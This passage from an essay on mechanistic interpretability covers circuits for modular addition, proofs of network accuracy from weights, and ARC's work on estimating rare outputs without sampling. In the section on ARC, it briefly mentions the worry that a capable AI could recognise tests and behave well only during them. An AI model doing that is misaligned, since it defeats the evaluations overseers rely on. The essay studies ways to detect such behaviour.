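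Both kinds of network can add perfectly, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others, so ordinary accuracy tests can't distinguish them. But when Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain differences between a and b. A Clock network cut down in the same way showed no such dependence on the difference. As with the two explanations of the Millennium Bridge, the difference between the two algorithms affected the results only once conditions changed.

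The strength of attention and the width of the network largely determined which method appeared. Other networks used neither method. By a fairly strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Researchers evidently cannot infer which algorithm a network uses from the task and a perfect score alone.

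### One plan behind several methods

Later work suggests that these methods have more in common than it first seemed. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, and argue that they all follow one general plan. The plan resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency favours a group of answers, and only the right answer is in every group. For 40 + 90, frequency 14 favours 9, 17 and 25, and frequency 35 rules out 9 and 25. The resemblance is only approximate, since the modulus, 113, is prime and can't be split into factors like 7 and 13.

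This account also says something about moduli that nobody has tried. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network has m randomly chosen frequencies, and

m > 2 ln n / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then at least half the time the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score. With δ = 0.1, a modulus of 113 needs four frequencies, and a modulus ten times as large needs only six. The theorem shows that so few are enough, and doesn't show that training will stop there. But when the researchers counted frequencies in trained networks over a wide range of moduli, the number did grow roughly as a logarithm. There was one exception. Networks with a single hidden layer and a fixed code for the input numbers learned about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken's team don't know why.

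Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. They analysed hundreds of networks, as well as a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong's team had published. In both published networks, the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc, the shape that the Pizza's halfway points make. This is good evidence that the two share an early step, but they aren't interchangeable, because Zhong's team had found that a Clock's scores depended much less on the difference between a and b than a Pizza's did. A description that covers both is too general to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

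Researchers have also begun to explain where the frequencies come from. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the random starting weights largely determine which one dominates. That would explain why every run ended with different frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis starts from waves, so it can't explain why training produces them at all. Explaining this might let researchers predict which tasks will produce waves.

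### Other operations, and two explanations that both fell short

Modular addition is an example of a group, which in mathematics is roughly a set of things with a reversible rule for combining any two of them into a third. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the account of angles to networks trained on such groups. A matrix (a grid of numbers) can represent a rearrangement much as an angle represents a number, and they concluded that the network multiplies the matrices for the two rearrangements. Stander and colleagues then studied the same kind of network on the same task and concluded instead that its neurons sort the rearrangements into subsets, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place, and use these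 to narrow down the answer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on the five-object task. All the networks they examined had the properties that both earlier teams had noticed, but neither team had explained exactly how the neurons combine to produce an answer. In Wu's account, the matrices shuffle a small set of arrows among themselves, and the network needs a neuron for every pair of arrows. This explains why networks in the first study used one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The more common kind needs only five arrows, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten arrows and 100 neurons.

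The new explanation was still incomplete. Wu and colleagues converted it into proofs about each network's accuracy, a method the next section explains, and could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. They obtained no guarantee for about half, and inspection showed that many of these departed from the explanation. All 100 networks had the same design and task but differed in their random starting weights, so a researcher who fully understood one would have had only about an even chance of understanding the next.

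Wu's team also cast doubt on a common way of testing explanations, which is to alter parts of a network and observe the effects. Stander's team had used this test to support its explanation. Wu's team made the same alterations in a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results also appeared to support it, so an explanation can pass such a test without being right.

Sometimes a known algorithm works for a task that seems to need a new one. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo 113 had found a jumble of frequencies and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from listing the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 81 is 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶, which is 729, or 51 modulo 113. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a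 few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding angles.

### Addition in large language models

A large language model learns addition from text along with everything else, and researchers have described its method in at least three ways.

Nikankin and colleagues call large models' method of arithmetic a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). Many neurons each recognise a pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, favours answers such as 5, 05 and 005. No single neuron can do the sum, but when enough of them favour overlapping sets of answers, the right answer usually scores highest.

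In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark report a method closer to the small network's. They found that three language models place numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line that tracks each number's size. In the model they examined in most detail, neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix position of the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn it into an answer.

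In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the total at about 92, and another computes from the 6 and the 9 that the answer must end in 5. Together these give 95.

The three accounts may be partly compatible. A circle with ten positions tracks the last digit, as Claude's exact path does, and a neuron that responds to one part of such a circle could easily look like a heuristic. But *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says a unified understanding of how these models do arithmetic is still missing.

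The accounts suggest different problems with longer numbers. In Anthropic's account, the estimate for 36 + 59 has to be within about 5 of the true total, because the candidates ending in 5 are ten apart (85, 95, 105). If the estimate is further out, the model's answer should be wrong by a multiple of 10. An estimate within 3% is accurate enough for a total of 95, but for a total of 9,500 it could be off by 285 in either direction, and that range contains 57 numbers with the right last digit. The two paths can't narrow these down to one, so the model would need another method for the middle digits.

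Language models usually split a long number into several tokens. The helix account gives each token a position on the helix but doesn't explain how the model carries from one token to the next. If the model uses a bag of heuristics, it should do well on sums where its neurons happen to overlap and badly on others, but it's hard to tell which sums those are without trying many.

The evidence for all three accounts comes from short sums, so it does not settle these predictions. GPT-J, one of the models with a helix, gets 80.5% of two-digit sums right. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, considers it an open question whether the mechanism works beyond the training range.

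*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours as for ordinary numbers. To find the month eight months after September, for example, it would presumably add 9 and 8 to get 17 and then convert that to May. The mechanism therefore carried over from one task to another within the same model, whereas someone who had studied only the small networks might have expected a circle of twelve months. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the heuristic neurons also carry over between sums written in symbols, words and code.

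### A task with nothing outside it

The network that adds modulo 113 accepts only the numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, because its input table has no other entries. The explanation's range of validity therefore can't extend beyond 12,769 sums, and a computer can run all of them in seconds. Researchers never have to rely on the explanation for a sum they can't check. It also helped them that mathematicians had long understood modular addition and its connection with circles.

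The result still matters for larger networks because it shows that ordinary training, without a designer or any requirement to be neat, can produce a mechanism that people can write as a formula and use to predict the effects of damage. Thompson's tone discriminator was much less encouraging. But nobody knows how often training produces such mechanisms in a language model, and the small networks that had perfect scores but no circles suggest that we shouldn't count on it.

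We can probably learn more about open-ended tasks from the failures than from the success. The five-object task has only 14,400 possible inputs, and experts who could check every one still published explanations that left out how the answer was computed. Because Wu's team demanded a guarantee, they discovered that their own explanation covered only about half of the networks. Anyone explaining a language model from a few hundred prompts has far fewer chances to notice such a gap.

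*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that addition is one of the cases showing that interpretability can, in principle, uncover the kind of organisation that would justify trust in a model. That is a fair claim about what is possible, but much of the trust in the small network comes from having checked every sum. The 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues report is an average over all the network's scores, so it allows the formula to be badly wrong about a few sums. They could find any such errors by checking all 12,769 sums. But there are about 10 billion possible pairs of five-digit numbers, and about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers. For 10⁴⁰ pairs, researchers would have to use the weights to prove a limit on how far the network can depart from the formula.

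## Finding the largest number: accuracy proved from a network's weights

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves limits of this kind for networks with an even simpler task. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The researchers chose lists of four because a computer could still test all 64⁴ of them, about 16.8 million, which let them compare each proved limit with the network's true accuracy.

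The networks are 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no neurons, trained from different random starts. Each trained on 384,000 random lists, fewer than 2.5% of the possible ones. After training, they answered 99.92% of all possible lists correctly on average.

### Attend to the largest number, then copy it

The head gives each number in the list an attention score, which depends mainly on the number's size. Increasing the number by 1 adds about 1.236 to its score. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so each number gets about e^1.236 = 3.44 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. In the list 12, 7, 40, 38, the head puts about 92% of its attention on 40, about 8% on 38 and almost none on the other two. It then copies what it attends to, which makes 40 the highest-scoring of the 64 possible answers. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about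 7, but only about one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

Gross and colleagues found this mechanism by inspecting the weights of one network, then used summary figures to confirm that it also fitted the other 150. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When they ablated the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

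An ablation result like that describes what happens on average. To guarantee the network's accuracy, the researchers also had to prove a limit on how much the ablated part could affect the output for any particular list. Their proofs have two parts. The first is a theorem, proved once, that for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, run on one network's weights, which gives that network's guaranteed minimum accuracy. The explanation helps people find a calculation that is much shorter than running the network on every list but still gives a useful figure.

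For example, suppose the list is 12, 7, 40, 38. If one ignores the order of the numbers, the right answer, 40, beats a given wrong answer exactly when a sum with one term for each number is positive:

f(12) + f(7) + f(40) + f(38) > 0

(The function f also depends on the last number in the list and on the two answers under comparison, but these stay the same throughout the example.) This sum is exactly halfway between two others:

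2f(12) + f(40) + f(38) and 2f(7) + f(40) + f(38)

These belong to the lists 12, 12, 40, 38 and 7, 7, 40, 38. If the network gets both right, it must get the original list right too. The researchers therefore only need to check lists made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most about 64³ such combinations, so they call this the cubic proof. Order matters slightly, so the calculation uses the worst-case order for each combination.

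The sub-cubic proof relies on more of the explanation. If attention rises steeply with size, numbers well below the largest should get too little of it to matter. The calculation treats all such numbers as a group and gives each of them the effect of the most harmful member. This leaves about 64² combinations. The guarantees below are averages over the 151 networks:

| Calculation | Cases, roughly | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
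|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 16.8 million | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 262,000 | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic proof | 4,096 | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The short calculation guarantees that the network gets at least 70.2% of lists right. The network also gets nearly all of the other 29.8% right, but the calculation can't prove this. Whatever it leaves out could have any value within known limits, and the guarantee has to hold even for the worst of those values.

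In one of the networks, attending to the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of every other answer. Attending to a smaller number could favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. Suppose the largest number is 40 and the only serious competitor is 39. The head attends to 39 about 1/3.44 as much as to 40, which reduces the 43 points to 12.5, still more than 7. The calculation therefore cannot prove the network right on this list, even though attending to 39 probably does far less harm in practice. If the competitor is 37, it gets only 1/3.44³ as much attention, which reduces the 43 points to about 1, so the right answer stays ahead.

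Some of this pessimism is avoidable. If two parts of a calculation both depend on the last number in the list, taking the worst case of each part separately might assume that number is 5 in one part and 60 in the other, which is impossible. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem with a simple rearrangement, which raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

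The cubic proof also works for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained new networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and in under two minutes the calculation guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%. There are about 10³⁶ lists of 20 numbers, too many for anyone to test, so the explanation supports a prediction about inputs that will mostly never be run. People hoped reverse engineering would make such predictions possible.

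### Small errors that compound

The method works poorly when a calculation passes through several stages, each with small, unexplained leftovers. Suppose a value in the first stage is the sum of 100 leftovers, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are unrelated, most of the leftovers cancel and the total is typically about 1 in size. Someone who knows only the sizes of the leftovers has to allow for a total of 10, in case all the signs agree.

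The second stage takes 100 such totals, multiplies each by +0.1 or −0.1, and adds them up. The signs again mostly cancel, so the result is still typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 100 × 10 × 0.1 = 100. After a third stage, the typical result is about 1 and the worst case is 1,000. The actual error stays about the same size while the worst-case bound grows tenfold at every stage. Multiplying everything out would give the exact error, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that work.

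Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors, because nobody knows of any structure in the leftovers that would show they cancel. The attention scores in their networks come from multiplying four grids of weights. The researchers removed the main patterns from each grid, and what remained looked like random noise. In one network, the product of these remainders changed the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. The scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 7, so the real error is small. When the researchers bounded the error using only a measure of each grid's size, they got 43, or about the difference in score between numbers six apart. A measure that takes less computation gave a bound of 2,732, several times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63.

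Multiplying some of the grids together and using a cleverer method reduced the limit to 5.67. The fastest version of that method, which never multiplies the grids together, gave a limit of 97, and guarantees from calculations of that type averaged only 31.6%.

Chip designers make equally pessimistic assumptions about noise, but these weaken their guarantees much less, because each gate restores the signal before the next wire adds more noise. The networks that find the largest number do nothing comparable until the end, when they pick the answer with the highest score. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short explanation of why errors don't build up. If so, a cleverer proof may not help much, and people who want guarantees may have to train networks differently.

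### How an explanation is found and how it is justified

Researchers may have to observe a network's behaviour to find an explanation, as Williams and colleagues hold, but the guarantees here don't depend on how the explanation was found. Gross and colleagues started from one network, but the guarantees would hold equally if they had guessed the explanation. If another network's attention did not increase with the size of the number, the same calculation would give a low figure for its accuracy, which would still be a true lower limit.

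Wu and colleagues made this separation explicit for their networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. They gave a checking program the network's weights and a label for each neuron, based on their explanation. The program then does the following:

- It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
- It works out how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
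- It uses the weights to limit how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
- It counts an input as correct only if the lead is greater than that difference.

If the lead is 10 and the difference is at most 6, the real network must be right, but if the difference could be 12, the program guarantees nothing. Wrong labels produce an idealised network that is far from the real one, so they lower the guarantee but can't make it false. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every input took 2.20 seconds. When Wu's team built a similar program from the explanation by Stander and colleagues, it guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

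That result is weaker evidence against the earlier explanation than it looks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation describes real features of the neurons, and that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary when they turned it into a calculation. So a proof can fail to support a partly right explanation, whereas their ablation-style tests had appeared to support a wrong one. The first mistake is safer for someone who has to rely on the network.

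In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against the qualities that philosophers of science look for in an explanation, such as accuracy and simplicity. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes many of those qualities into account. The amount of calculation in a proof is a natural measure of simplicity, because an explanation that captures more of the network's structure should leave less to calculate. But a short proof of high accuracy doesn't show that only the explanation behind it would have worked.

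### Conditions attached to the guarantee

The cubic proof's 95.3% guarantee assumes that all lists are equally likely. If a user's lists have other probabilities, but none is more than twice as likely as before, the 4.7% of lists without a guarantee make up at most 9.4% of what the user sees, so at least 90.6% of answers will be right. If some lists can be ten times as likely, the guarantee falls to 53%. It disappears beyond about 21 times for the cubic proof and at 3.4 times for the sub-cubic proof.

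A user who knows the new distribution can often do better than this by changing how much each group of lists counts, since the calculation handles the groups separately before adding up the results. Someone comparing close bids in an auction would still get little from the sub-cubic proof, because it most often fails to show that the network's answer is correct when the two largest numbers are close together.

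Someone also has to define success formally. This is easy when the task is to name the largest number, and Gross and colleagues' general theorem allows any precisely defined measure of success. But nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot's advice is harmful. A proof about a chatbot would have to use a substitute measure, and as with a chip's specification, a valid proof wouldn't help if the substitute were wrong.

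The guarantee also applies only to fixed weights. After further training, someone would have to repeat the calculation, though for these networks that is quick. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, and Gross and colleagues left bounding the resulting error to later work. A faulty processor could also produce a wrong answer from the right weights. Both gaps are minor compared with those in most knowledge of neural networks, and engineers already have methods for dealing with them.

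### Proofs for networks with neurons

Neurons make proofs harder. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied them in Pizza networks that add modulo 59 (*Modular addition without black-boxes*, 2024). Earlier researchers had described what the neurons achieve together, but had checked it by running every input. Yip's team found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate the area under it, which calculus gives exactly.

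The error in such an approximation depends on the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, so Yip and colleagues could use the weights to calculate an upper limit on the error for all inputs. In their main network, the limit was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the true area, depending on the frequency. The actual error was only 3% to 5%. Where rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap nearby, the errors partly cancel, but the team had no quick way to calculate by how much. The limit shows that the neurons roughly follow the explanation on every input, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's answers are right.

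The closer study also corrected the account of the Pizza by showing that the Clock formula fits the network's scores as a whole better, explaining 98% of their variation compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced this to weaker waves at twice the main frequencies, which help exactly when the two numbers are nearly opposite and the Pizza method fails.

### Attempts on language models

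*Interactions between crosscoder features* applies the approach to small language models that write simple stories. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a second network that researchers train to describe the first network's internal values, at many layers, as combinations of a few features. In principle, anyone could turn a crosscoder into a proof by a standard procedure, without writing a new proof by hand for each network and task. The procedure carries errors forward from layer to layer:

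error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and every layer adds a new error of 1, the limit on the total error after four layers is 40. With current crosscoders, the limits are too large to guarantee anything about a whole model, but they are informative within a single layer of neurons.

Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. The strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoders reproduced the model's internal values almost as well as before. This should make proofs easier, but the penalty changes only the description of the language model, not the model itself.

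In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed the model itself. He started with a language model about the size of GPT-2 and the task of closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits he extracted were nearly exact, but made some errors on prompts he hadn't used to find them. So he removed a normalisation step from the model, replaced some attention heads with short programs, and adjusted only the connections to those programs. The resulting circuit had three connections, and software verified that it chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set.

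A computer could have checked those 1,280 prompts by running them. The proof also shows that the answer stays the same under any small disturbance to the circuit's final internal values, and nobody could test every such disturbance. These results don't apply to the original model. Somani concludes that "we must build the object we can verify", much as engineers brace a beam so that the simple formula holds. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit he found needed all 144 of the model's attention heads.

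Another option is a guarantee that covers only some inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a finding about attention on one input and certify that it holds for every input within a set distance. This helps check whether the finding is a fluke, but it doesn't cover inputs further away.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that methods which use proofs to guarantee a model's accuracy, or to verify its circuits, still work only on small models. Gross and colleagues see this mainly as a problem of understanding, since a proof can't be short if researchers don't know what the network is doing. But even for the small networks they understood well, worst-case assumptions weakened the guarantee considerably. One alternative is to give up certainty and assume that unexplained effects are unrelated instead of as harmful as possible.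 Gabriel Wu (2024) did this in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* for a network that finds the largest of ten numbers. Wu estimated from the weights that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 99.992%, compared with a true figure of 99.990%.

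## Finding the second-largest number: estimates made without running the network

Gabriel Wu once interned at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose researchers want to estimate, from a network's weights, how often it would do something catastrophic. They worry that a sufficiently intelligent system could recognise tests and behave well in all of them. Unlike the proofs for the largest-number networks, their estimates guarantee nothing about the worst case and only have to be close on average.

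People normally estimate a network's average behaviour by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and averaging the results. This is inductive, because it infers the behaviour on unseen inputs from the behaviour on seen ones. A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network whose inputs are strings of n bits. Suppose a crude analysis of the weights suggests only that the average output is 0, and someone then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs, because nothing known about the structure justifies assuming that the other million or so inputs also give 1. If the network really does always output 1, ARC's researchers expect that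 there is a short explanation, but the estimator can't return 1 without it.

For most purposes the sampler's answer is better. If even 5% of the outputs were something other than 1, a run of 100 random inputs would miss them less than 1% of the time. The mechanistic rule is more useful for events too rare to appear in any sample. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

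10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this, while about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately.

This estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If some unusual kind of input made all three hold together once in a billion runs, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from examining the network's internals.

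### The matching sampling principle

ARC's researchers conjecture that every network design has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided the estimator is given a short explanation of the particular network. They call this the matching sampling principle.

To state it in symbols, let M be the design, θ the weights, and M_θ(c, x) the output. The input has two random parts. The estimator has to average over x, while c, the context, determines which average it has to find. Running the network on 1/ε² random values of x gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so 10,000 runs correspond to ε = 0.01. The estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and ε. It may take about as long as those runs would, and π may be about as long as θ. The conjecture is that some mechanistic G and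 some π always satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

E_x and E_c are averages over x and c, and Var_x is the variance as x changes. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the average squared error of sampling. If there were only one average to find, the explanation could simply include it. The context prevents this because it is chosen at random after the explanation is written, so an explanation that works must include information about how the network works.

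Suppose a circuit of logic gates has 100 input bits, and a crude analysis estimates its average output as 0.5 when it is really 0.49. About 10,000 runs would detect the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it, and an explanation can identify the cause. For example, the circuit might compute (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). Treating the two halves as independent gives an average of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but they share x₂, so the correct average is 1/8. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49% in that case, but an explanation can identify the ten bits, and the estimator can then check every combination.

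This is a reasonable argument for small circuits, but the conjecture covers everything a computer can do. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that, if the conjecture is true, we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

ARC's researchers also have no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives their usual informal definition, that a mechanistic estimator never assumes unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. This applies to parts of the network as well as the whole, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator cannot assume they are correlated on others. That restriction would exclude many of the inferences that researchers draw from ablation and patching. The missing definition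 is a serious gap because sampling meets all the conjecture's other conditions, so the conjecture would be almost trivial without the word "mechanistic".

Only the estimator, a program, uses the explanation, so people don't need to be able to read it. ARC expects that it could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. If it is unreadable, a person can only use it to get more estimates from the program, while an engineer who understands a beam can also think about questions that nobody had in mind when writing the formula.

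The estimator doesn't have to check the explanation either. In the compact proofs, a wrong explanation could only weaken the guarantee, but here it could produce a wrong estimate. To address this, ARC proposes that a separate procedure would build the explanation during training, taking about as long as the training itself, and that researchers would show this procedure to be accurate on average. Users would then trust the procedure, much as engineers trust a steelmaker's tests. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such a procedure. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommends a series of critical essays by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, who counts finding explanations among the main obstacles.

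### Three small trained networks

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large ones completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 8, 5, the right answer is the third position. These three networks are recurrent, meaning they read the list one number at a time and update a few neurons after each.

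The smallest has two neurons and ten weights, and reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC's researchers worked out a perfect version by hand. After both numbers, its neurons hold

max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁)

If the first neuron is positive, x₀ is smaller, and if the second is positive, x₁ is smaller.

The trained network comes close to this. It compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the weights, and picks whichever is smaller. The plane of x₀ and x₁ divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, each with its own a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, any difference between a₀ and a₁ favors the right answer. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. In those two wedges, a₀ and a₁ differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a slightly tilted line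 and is wrong about the points between the two lines.

The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian at each end of the line. The two slivers together take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a full circle, and

2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000

The researchers drew both numbers from the same bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely. The network should therefore be wrong about once in 13,000 times, which is very close to the measured rate. Deducing the error rate took only a handful of calculations, compared with tens of thousands of runs to measure it.

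The same deduction applies to inputs unlike those the researchers used. Multiplying both numbers by 1,000 multiplies both sides of the comparison by 1,000, so the network must be just as accurate on numbers in the thousands, even though the bell curve rarely produces anything beyond 3. It must also fail on numbers that are almost equal. Given 10.000 and 10.003, it picks the same position whichever comes first, so it is wrong in one of the two orders. This knowledge of the network is as good as an engineer's knowledge of a beam, which includes the load at which it yields.

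To judge whether an explanation is complete, ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much luck the explanation leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no check that could equally have gone the other way costs one bit, and agreement to within 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048) costs 11. For this network the account is:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four weights exceeds 1 in size | 14 |
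| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four safe wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two wedges | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total does not exceed the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select its weights. Forty bits plausibly meets this standard, though nobody has directly measured how much optimisation training used.

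Checking every region separately soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries between its regions to shorten the calculation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less understand this network, but are less sure of it than of the first. They also used their analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

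The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Nobody has explained its accuracy, but the researchers identified what five of its neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one position left out, minus the latest number. Leaving out a position is useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum is the second-largest number. In the list 3, 8, 5, leaving out the 8 gives 5, while leaving out either of the others gives 8.

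The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons. The trained network has only 16, so it must work differently. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections and no known role. The descriptions of the first five are only approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons. So the researchers know what some of the parts do but can't combine this knowledge into an estimate for the whole.

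Sampling is hard for these estimates to match. About 450 runs are enough to estimate this network's accuracy to within roughly one percentage point, and they take about 1.3 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. A lucky guess of 95% would also be close to the true accuracy, so ARC asks for a method that works on average with random noise added to the weights.

Martin Keane has since posted a partial analysis of the network online. He found that one neuron compares each new number fairly cleanly with the largest so far, which agrees with ARC's account. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, which neurons are cut off at zero depends on the gap between their positions, but when it comes after, it cuts off all the neurons that make comparisons. The network reached 100% accuracy when every input except the two largest was set to zero, so its mistakes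 must come from interference by the other eight numbers. This narrows the problem, but Keane says there is more going on than he understands. A mechanistic estimate based on his findings would require deducing from the weights how much the other numbers interfere. In June 2026 ARC's researchers still described trained networks as a challenge "even for tiny models", and apparently nobody has matched sampling on this one.

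### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's researchers have done much better with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They drew the weights at random and tried to find each network's average output when each input is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

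For a single neuron, this is a textbook calculation. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 3 and 4. The weighted sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron replaces negative sums with zero, and the average of what remains is

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

A sampler who ran the neuron 10,000 times would typically be off by about 0.03.

The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow bell curves and are related to one another, since they come from the same original inputs. The researchers use cumulant propagation, which carries a summary of all the possible values from layer to layer instead of the values from a single input. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order ones measure how much each value varies and how pairs of values vary together. Third-order and higher cumulants measure departures from bell curves. For layers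 n neurons wide, keeping cumulants up to order K makes the squared error shrink in proportion to 1/nᴷ, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

For networks of a fixed depth, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that the best version takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², provided that ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the new method is faster by a factor of the width, apart from constants. The proof covers only neurons whose response is a polynomial, but the experiments used ordinary ones. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic. (It often took longer on an actual computer, because Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the researchers had made no serious attempt to optimise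 it for the hardware.)

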